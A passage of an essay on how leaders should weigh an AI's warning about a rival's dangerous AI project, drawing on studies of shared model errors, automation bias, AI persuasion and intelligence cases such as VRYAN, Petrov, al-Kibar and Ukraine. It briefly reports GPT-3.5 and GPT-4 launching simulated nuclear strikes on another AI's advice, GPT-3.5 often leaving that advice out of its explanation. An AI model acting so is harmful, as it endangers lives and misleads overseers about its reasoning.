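| Repeats half of the false alarms | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |

Both versions of the second AI could look equally accurate when tested alone, each flagging 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of safe ones. Evaluators could tell the versions apart only by comparing the two systems' errors on the same cases, which the fictional projects would make possible.

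Adding more systems does not necessarily help. If a forged document makes every AI flag the same 24.5 safe projects, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous cannot rise above about 42 per cent, however many systems agree. Disagreement can be more informative. If a fully independent second AI clears a project that the first one flagged, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 27 per cent to about 4 per cent.

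Studies of existing models suggest that two models are unlikely to be fully independent of each other. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, although random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

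Models from the same company, or with the same design, shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Buying the best available AI from a different company may therefore provide a weaker check than leaders expect.

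*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

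These studies do not give a number for the table. Kim and colleagues measured how often models agree when both are wrong, whereas the table depends on how often the second AI is wrong when the first one is. The questions were also not about secret AI projects. But with so much overlap on exam questions, leaders would be unwise to assume that the answer is 87 per cent. They would do better to choose a second AI with different training and different files, even if it is somewhat less accurate, or to send people to check the original evidence.

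### The KGB's computer model

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer to warn of an attack by a rival. The most detailed official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government later declassified in part. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and read hundreds of documents. It called its account of Soviet thinking plausible but based on incomplete evidence.

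The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The name VRYAN was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model contained 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

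The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts thought a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, but preferred 70 for a margin of safety. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks, according to the review, though its source for this claim is redacted. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month, though only a few of its members took part in discussions of security.

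The score may have been roughly right. Soviet power probably was declining relative to American power, and the board thought that an accurate model would have shown Soviet nuclear forces to be highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. The KGB's mistake was in what it inferred from the score. Its analysts had assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it became much stronger, so they could use the computer only to estimate how close the United States was to that point. More data on currency reserves could not have tested the assumption. An AI could make the same mistake by measuring a rival's growing computing power accurately and treating it as evidence that the rival will lose control of its AI.

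Fear also shaped what the KGB collected. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Moscow then ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, and some of them thought the short deadlines led to badly designed instructions. The officers had to watch for movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and even of fine jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, those in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything new. A CIA monograph (1997) adds that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in the search, and that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced Soviet fears. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German files showing that the country's intelligence service worked with the KGB on the warning system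 until 1989.

It is unclear how much the computer influenced Soviet leaders. The board found no evidence that they had tied it to military plans, but suspected that they trusted it because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They were certainly nervous. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert in November 1983, when NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The board believed that the leaders' fear was real, but could not tell how strong it was. American intelligence had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war and that their claims of one were propaganda. A rival's leaders may likewise be acting on a false warning from their own AI while others assume they are bluffing.

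Some KGB officers could have corrected the warning of an American surprise attack. None of those in London who specialised in political reporting believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the London office had been sending alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands, and the officers thought this might be part of the problem. Before acting on the AI's warning, the head of government could ask the analysts whose reports the AI has read whether they believe its conclusion.

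## How much weight people give to advice from AI

After all these checks, the head of government would still have to decide how much to trust the AI. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the foreign project will cause a catastrophe, the AI estimates 50 per cent, and the leader settles on 30, giving the AI's estimate the same weight as their own. That is too much weight if the AI is usually wrong about such projects, and too little if it is usually right.

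People sometimes follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence (automation bias) and sometimes reject it even when it is more accurate than the alternative (algorithm aversion). Researchers have mostly studied these tendencies in people with far less power than a head of government, and on questions much easier than whether a rival AI project is dangerous.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant played ten real ones. In each round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to study a picture with some identifying features hidden before answering. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the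 participant could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Their response to the AI depended on how familiar they were with the technology, for instance from friends or the news. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the least familiar people switched 19 per cent of the time after hearing from the AI, compared with 29 per cent of those with moderate familiarity, the highest rate, and 22 per cent of the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Scores on a two-question quiz about AI followed a similar pattern, but only 25 people answered both questions correctly, so the study provides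 little evidence about real experts.

These percentages measure influence rather than error, since switching to the right answer is not a mistake. The survey also dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. A head of government who now uses one every day but has never studied how it fails could be near the peak of the curve.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), tests whether military training helps. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public group did so in 9.0 per cent.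 Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public group about 18 per cent.

The cadets had studied AI as part of their education, but they were also better than the public at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right compared with 52 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for this difference in skill. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made hardly any difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

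Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate aversion. The researchers say they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with them. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the AI.

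### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz and two colleagues, the system reported the strike with the "highest" confidence. At the time, KGB officers abroad were sending Moscow fortnightly reports on signs of an American attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to alert the Soviet leadership. He later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

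Petrov was right. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov had doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and knew the system was new and had not been tested much. He received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

Petrov could compare the alarm with what he expected a real attack to look like. Nobody knows what an AI project looks like five months before it causes a catastrophe, so the head of government would have less to compare the AI's opinion with. Petrov was also only one officer, and someone else on duty that night might have passed the alarm on.

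For an undergraduate thesis, a student had 113 people play American decision-makers in five imaginary crises with North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the student had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI was reliable in all four, another's raised an obviously unreasonable alarm in one of them, and a third group had no AI.

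In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Of the people whose AI had always been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail.

The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no lives were at stake. The thesis also didn't test the same advice from a human, so participants might have followed any adviser with a perfect record. Still, it is alarming that four good forecasts were apparently enough to persuade some people to start a nuclear war against the evidence in front of them.

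More encouragingly, a single failure removed the effect. Staff could present the AI's worst past mistakes to the head of government before he or she reads the warning, though this might make the leader too sceptical. The thesis did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would also ignore it when it was right and the visible evidence was misleading.

The student also gave the scenarios to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Without an AI assessment, neither model launched in any of ten attempts at the final crisis. When given an assessment from an AI that had always been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation didn't mention the assessment. If newer models behave at all similarly, leaders who want a second AI's opinion should get it before showing that AI the first one's warning.

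### Soldiers who had to approve strikes

In more realistic experiments, soldiers trusted AI less than they trusted people. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI system that recommends military targets. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

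Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, which many legal scholars had assumed would make human approval a formality. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

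This result may be compatible with the thesis. The Israeli study compared AI advice with human advice, while the thesis compared AI advice with no advice. People could prefer a human adviser and still follow an AI too readily when it is their only adviser. The thesis participants had also just watched their AI succeed four times.

When the Israeli participants received more detailed information, the gap between the AI and the human officers disappeared. That would be good if the details helped people spot mistakes, but details can also make a false report more convincing, as the accurate technical details in Curveball's false account of mobile laboratories did. The AI in the opening case could supply as much plausible detail as the head of government had time to read.

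### Senior officials and executives

The closest evidence on people who advise a head of government comes from Britain. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study done for the Alan Turing Institute at the request of two British intelligence organisations. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials from across the government. In the exercise, the officials received invented but technically plausible findings from an AI system.

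The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than is usual for other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a system whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources they could understand. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out the cause. They thought an AI finding could justify an investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

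A similar group would probably treat the warning in the opening case as a reason to find out more. Much of the warning is about what will cause an AI to fail, which is close to the kind of claim the British officials trusted least. They would want supporting evidence from a defector, an intercepted message or an inspection. If the warning is true, seeking that evidence first could be sensible with four months left but disastrous with four days left.

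The exercise involved only 16 people, who knew researchers were watching and may have been more careful as a result. It also took place in January 2024, when AI made obvious mistakes much more often. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less reassurance as they got used to AI in daily life. If that has happened, participants in the same exercise today could be less cautious, whether or not the AI deserved more trust.

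Some officials would also struggle to question the AI about its methods. Hughes and colleagues found that decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly. They cite evidence to Britain's Covid inquiry that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, found it hard to understand key statistics and charts during the pandemic. They recommend offering decision-makers a short expert briefing immediately before any important decision that depends on AI. In the opening case, the experts would have to come from outside the company that owns the AI.

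Business leaders have shown less caution. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half could discuss the question with one another. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and forecast better.

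A single share price is a poor test of accuracy, since the optimistic forecasts would have looked good if Nvidia's shares had soared that month. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because talking to a chatbot had given the executives little reason to be surer about next month's price. A head of government who consults the AI alone could also become more confident without good reason, so it would be wise to discuss the warning with ministers before asking the AI more questions.

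Logg, Minson and Moore reportedly found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice too little weight, which made their forecasts less accurate. Surveys cited in the West Point study found that US military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and supervise it. However, survey answers may be a poor guide to how people would act in a crisis, and none of this work involved heads of government.

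### Two missile systems and two kinds of training

An organisation can teach its staff to trust a machine too much or too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two air-defence systems with very similar functions, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles, identify which are hostile, and can fire without a human order, though an operator can stop them from firing.

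The US Army taught its crews to rely on the Patriot air defence system, which had been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Its guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and did too little to develop judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system wrongly classified allied aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the mistaken target.

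The Navy put more trust in its sailors. Several of them helped identify each aircraft, even when its Aegis system could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that some of the equipment might malfunction. This approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

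People accepted a machine's mistake in the first case and overlooked a machine's correct answer in the second. The Vincennes crew may not have deliberately rejected the information from Aegis, since they seem not to have taken it in under stress. Two disasters cannot show which approach is safer overall, but they do show that requiring a human to approve an attack does not ensure that anybody will check the reason for it.

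A head of government's office would have its own default response to a warning, perhaps one that nobody chose. If staff prepare a strike as soon as the AI issues a warning, and officials have to find a reason to cancel it, the office is working like a Patriot crew. If staff have to wait for a second source to support the warning before they start preparing, the response to a true warning may come too late. Officials could practise with both true and false warnings to get used to accepting some and rejecting others.

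Civilian managers can make the same mistake as a Patriot crew, even with months to think. Kahn and colleagues also describe how a faulty accounting system at Britain's Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong. This is closer to the opening case than an air battle is, because the system's records implied that people had done wrong. The number of supposed thieves should have made managers suspect the software. Similarly, if an AI that used to flag one dangerous project a year suddenly flags thirty, a fault in the AI is at least as plausible as thirty new dangers.

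### Why being convinced proves little

The head of government would probably want to question the AI personally and might be convinced. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes.

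A conversation with a human debater moved people 8.3 points further towards the proposal than a chat about something non-political did, and a conversation with the AI moved them another 4.6 points beyond that. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

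Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

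The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so it did not need to believe a proposal was good in order to persuade people of it. An AI's success in convincing a leader is therefore weak evidence that its warning is true, and the evidence is weaker the more easily the AI can persuade people of false claims. Suppose a flagged project has a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier illustration, and the AI would convince the leader 90 per cent of the time if the project is dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it is safe. Once convinced, the leader should still put the chance of danger at only about 29 per cent. If the adviser were equally convincing about a dangerous project but convinced the leader only 30 per cent of the time about a safe one, the figure would be about 53 per cent.

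Changing someone's view of a British policy by a few points is much easier than persuading a leader to start a war. Most of the conversations lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants had no advisers or classified files. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, but it did not disappear, so even a well-briefed head of government would be unwise to assume they were immune.

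Staff could reduce the AI's advantage by limiting its warning to a few pages and giving people time to check each claim before the leader talks to it. They could also ask a fresh copy of the AI to argue that the foreign project is safe. If the leader finds both cases convincing, that feeling can't guide the decision, which should depend on evidence that someone other than the AI can check.

### Trusting AI on routine matters and rejecting it on grave ones

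None of these experiments comes very close to the opening case. Most participants had no more than a minute or two to answer a question with a known answer, such as whose aircraft was in a picture. The executives made a real forecast, but only about a share price. The British officials had a realistic discussion, but it was about election security and they did not have to authorise force. No study tested whether a head of government would order an attack because of an AI's forecast of catastrophe. Crisis exercises come closer, though their participants also know that nobody will die.

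The experiments also test only what people do after an AI gives advice. But automation bias can make people overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it. If the AI had never flagged the foreign project, the intelligence services might not have looked at it, and nobody would have recorded the omission as a mistake.

The mixed results make more sense if the same person can trust AI too much in one situation and too little in another. Checking a machine takes effort, and people stop doing it when the machine is nearly always right. A review of earlier experiments cited in the West Point study found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while reading emails and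 taking calls, which he knew he wasn't supposed to do.

A decision to bomb another country is different because it could kill people and the leader would have to justify it. "The AI advised it" would be a poor explanation to give parliament or the families of the dead, so the leader has a strong reason to demand evidence that other people can understand, as the British officials did in the exercise. The need to justify an attack could also make a leader reject a sound warning, since people tend to blame someone less for failing to prevent harm than for causing the same amount of harm.

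Time pressure can undo this caution. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that decision-makers are more likely to rely on intuition when they must act quickly. He also expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, then often trust it too little as it improves, and possibly judge it accurately once they have experience with it. A leader could be at different stages for different uses of AI, relying on it completely for translation while dismissing its forecasts of war.

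This combination is risky because the decision whether to attack depends on many routine ones. Suppose the intelligence services use an AI to translate 5,000 of the rival's messages, and it makes a serious mistake in one in 200. An analyst who checks the first 50 will probably find nothing wrong and stop checking, although the full set will contain about 25 serious mistakes. Other staff may let an AI choose which messages deserve attention, summarise them and draft the leader's morning briefing. Nobody treats these tasks as decisions about war, so they get less scrutiny than a proposal to attack would.

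A head of government who would never order a strike on an AI's word alone might ask human analysts for a second opinion. But the analysts could honestly confirm the warning because they had read the same mistranslated messages as the AI. The leader should ask them which original documents they have read themselves, and whether an AI chose those documents.

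## Stating confidence to a leader: Syria in 2007 and Ukraine in 2022

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed American officials evidence that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. President George W. Bush believed the evidence but declined to bomb the reactor. In late 2021 the United States and Britain began warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. The French and German intelligence services and Ukraine's president doubted this almost until Russian troops crossed the border. Both warnings were right, and both reached people who remembered the false alarm about Iraq's weapons.

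### The reactor at al-Kibar

Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, brought the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, colour photographs of a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. American analysts had known about it since about 2005 and called it "enigmatic", because they could not tell from satellite images what it was for. Hayden did not know how Mossad had obtained the photographs. In an interview for Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, he recalled asking his experts to look for signs of doctoring. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture, but found the rest authentic. At a press briefing a year later, published as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials said that the windows, doors and holes in the walls in the photographs matched the satellite images.

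Bush told his intelligence chiefs to keep the matter secret and to be sure. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how they brought in a private analyst and a group of CIA weapons analysts, none of whom knew about the case. The private analyst received the images without being told where the building was and recognised a North Korean reactor within days. The CIA analysts had orders to prove that it was something else. They considered a chemical weapons site, a missile project and a vanity project of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they could find was a fake reactor. The CIA had not been this thorough before deciding that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

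### Four judgements and a disputed briefing

Hayden presented the results to Bush and his advisers in June. The journalist Bob Woodward reported Hayden's four judgements in his Bangor Daily News column *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* (2011). The reasons in the table come from the 2008 press briefing.

| Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Dozens of photographs, many from inside |
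| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for ten years | High | Repeated visits by North Korean nuclear officials |
| North Korea built this reactor | Medium | Its close resemblance to North Korea's own reactor, and a cargo shipment |
| It is part of a nuclear weapons programme | Low | No power lines, and no other plausible use |

Vice-President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but nobody else at the meeting supported him. Bush later told Israel's prime minister that he could not justify a strike "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria demolished the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor, but in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Syria had failed to declare one. No public evidence has settled the fourth judgement in the same way.

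According to Woodward, Hayden stressed the low confidence in that judgement, and later told others that he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike because the intelligence was weak. Hayden disputed this in Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011). He wrote that he had told the president al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, because Syria would hardly have taken such a risk for anything less. He said he had called this "low confidence" only because the CIA could not find other parts of the programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel or any work on a warhead.

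The 2008 briefing supports Hayden's account. One official told reporters that the agencies believed the reactor was for weapons, and that the label showed how much evidence they had and did not mean "more or less sure". But the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thinks Hayden was probably one of the two anonymous officials who did most of the talking, so the briefing may not be independent confirmation. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, also recall that Hayden made his belief clear. They took part in the deliberations, but they were defending Cheney, whose case looks better if everyone believed in the weapons programme.

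It is harder to establish whether Hayden wanted to discourage a strike. He told Ynet that the United States had more or less "used up all of our preemptive attack chips", and his analysts feared that bombing the reactor would start a war with Syria. So he had an opinion about the policy, which makes Woodward's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Either way, the four labels seem to have described the evidence accurately. A briefer can influence a decision just by choosing which accurate statement to stress, and an AI could do the same.

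### What the missing sites meant

In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Lewis wrote that he could not understand why the failure to find sites for making fuel or extracting plutonium had reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where the sites were. His objection is a good one, because the same agencies had looked at al-Kibar for about two years without recognising it. As with the inspections in Iraq, a failed search is weak evidence if it was unlikely to succeed. For instance, analysts who were 95 per cent sure of a weapons programme, and had a 30 per cent chance of finding its other sites, should still have been 93 per cent sure after finding none.

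The missing sites were, however, evidence about timing, since Syria could not make a bomb without extracting the plutonium. Hayden told Ynet that Bush concluded "this is not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this". This differs from the reason Bush says he gave the Israelis, and better intelligence about Syria's intentions would not have addressed it.

But the reactor's start-up set an earlier deadline than the first bomb. The CIA thought the reactor could start operating at any time from August 2007, after some weeks or months of testing. Dagan wanted to bomb it before it started, because destroying a working reactor could spread radioactive material. Lewis also argued that the time to strike was before start-up. The AI in the opening case should likewise tell leaders the last date on which each response would still work, which could be well before the predicted catastrophe.

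Iraq influenced the decision in several ways. In his memoir, quoted by Dawn, Cheney said Bush's other advisers were still smarting from the bad intelligence about Iraq. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, argues in Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the intelligence agencies were unwilling to support another big military operation based mainly on their own reports. Zenko thinks Bush, who was already fighting two wars, worried most about the consequences of another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. In that case, Bush might have declined to attack even if Hayden had put the fourth judgement more strongly.

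### Being sure without much evidence

Hayden was nearly certain of something for which he had little direct evidence. A probability estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and a confidence level describes how good the basis for that estimate is. An analyst who knows nothing about an election between two candidates might give each a 50 per cent chance. Another analyst might give the same figure after a rigorous study showed the race was even, and that estimate would deserve much more confidence.

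People easily confuse how likely a claim is with how confident analysts are in their assessment of it. After the 2008 briefing, The Washington Times (2008) reported that the lack of a plutonium plant gave "little confidence that the facility was meant for weapons development", which sounds as if the officials doubted it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that "high confidence" in the 2002 estimate on Iraq could have meant that analysts thought the claim 90 per cent likely, or that they thought it 60 per cent likely and mostly agreed with one another.

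They propose replacing the single label with answers to three questions:

- How much does the estimate depend on evidence about this case, as opposed to what the analyst believed beforehand?
- How widely do reasonable analysts disagree about it?
- How much could it change if leaders waited for more information?

The answers can differ a great deal, as they did before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. The head of the CIA team looking for him was 95 per cent confident that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, was 60 per cent confident. When President Barack Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while recent successes had made the counterterrorism officers confident. The evidence never became conclusive, but between autumn 2010 and spring 2011 the agencies ran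 out of practical ways to learn more, and the risk that the people in the compound would leave kept growing. Obama then ordered the raid.

To find out whether officials use such distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60 or 75 per cent. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed with one another and whether more study could change their assessment. Officials were more willing to act when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed and when more study would not change the assessment. Better evidence seemed to have a similar effect, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

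The officials also rated their willingness to wait on a seven-point scale. When more study could change the assessment, their average rating was 5.3 if analysts disagreed and 5.2 if analysts agreed. When more study could not change it, the averages were 5.0 and 4.3. These ratings are sensible on the whole, though it is not obvious why anyone should wait because of a disagreement that more study will not resolve. The officials had an easier task than Bush because somebody had already separated the answers for them. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three questions together.

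Officials' own probability estimates are often inaccurate too. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. He found that the officials tend to be overconfident, according to The Japan Times' *Decision maker, be careful of loudest voices* (2025). A leader who hears "70 per cent" from an AI and "95 per cent" from a minister should not assume that the minister knows more.

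Many decision theorists would object that Bush should have ignored the confidence label, because a 95 per cent chance justifies the same action whether the estimate is based on photographs or on general knowledge of Syria. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that many people think it wrong for a government to harm others without concrete evidence, just as a jury should not convict someone because people like the defendant are usually guilty. The label also matters to a decision theorist if the leader can wait and learn more.

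### Who doubted the invasion of Ukraine

By the summer of 2021, American and British intelligence had seen a small group of senior Russians planning a full invasion of Ukraine, according to an official in the BBC's *Ukraine*. Even in London, some people could hardly believe the reports. Many changed their minds late in the year, when the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues Britain's official assessments, judged an invasion "highly likely".

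France's military intelligence service had also followed the Russian build-up closely. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that the service expected a conquest to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost; by August 2023, US officials were privately putting Russian casualties at 300,000. But it wrongly assumed that President Vladimir Putin would weigh that cost as French officers would. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told the CIA's director that there would be no invasion, and he was in Ukraine when it began.

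Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his closest advisers also thought that an invasion would be irrational. Zelensky feared that panic would wreck the economy and make people flee, which gave him another reason to play down the warnings. In January 2022 he asked President Joe Biden to "calm down the messaging". Because he had this motive, it is hard to tell how much of what he said in public he believed. His commanders expected the main attack in the east, and at first the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to one.

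According to a Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), the allies had the flawed intelligence on Iraq in mind in all their discussions. François Heisbourg, a longtime adviser to French officials, said that people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". The Americans added to this distrust by withholding intercepted messages and details of their human sources, which they wanted to protect. The allies therefore had to take the agencies' conclusions about Putin's plans on trust, as they had with Iraq's weapons.

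Iraq cannot be the whole explanation, though. Britain had made the same mistake about Iraq, yet its intelligence services were among the first to see the invasion of Ukraine coming. Officials in London and Kyiv had trouble believing in a major European war for reasons that had nothing to do with Iraq. The memory of Iraq also did some good, because it led Britain to adopt the strict assessment process that finally persuaded its officials.

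The warnings also included wrong dates. Officials expected an attack on 20 January, and then Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Kahl later mentioned such mistakes when explaining his service's doubts. Yet American officials had said in December that Putin had not made up his mind, so they were predicting the date of an attack he might not yet have decided to launch. An AI's forecast of "about five months" would have the same problem if the rival had not yet decided when to start its next training run. If the fifth month passed quietly, people might dismiss a warning that was wrong only about the date.

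### What publishing the intelligence achieved

The American and British governments published much of what they knew, including the size of the Russian force and Moscow's plans to install a puppet government in Kyiv and stage fake Ukrainian attacks as a pretext for war. The disclosures didn't stop the invasion, but officials told the BBC that they made it harder for Moscow to present the war as self-defence, and made the Western response faster and more united. These officials were judging their own campaign, and nobody knows how the allies would have responded without it. Gustafson and colleagues also credit the warnings with giving governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, including British anti-tank missiles that proved important.

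Journalists could check part of the case because private companies sold satellite images of the troops. But publishing intelligence also shows an adversary what to hide. In 2007 the US government instead kept quiet about the reactor, even after Israel had bombed it, because it feared that public humiliation would push Assad to retaliate.

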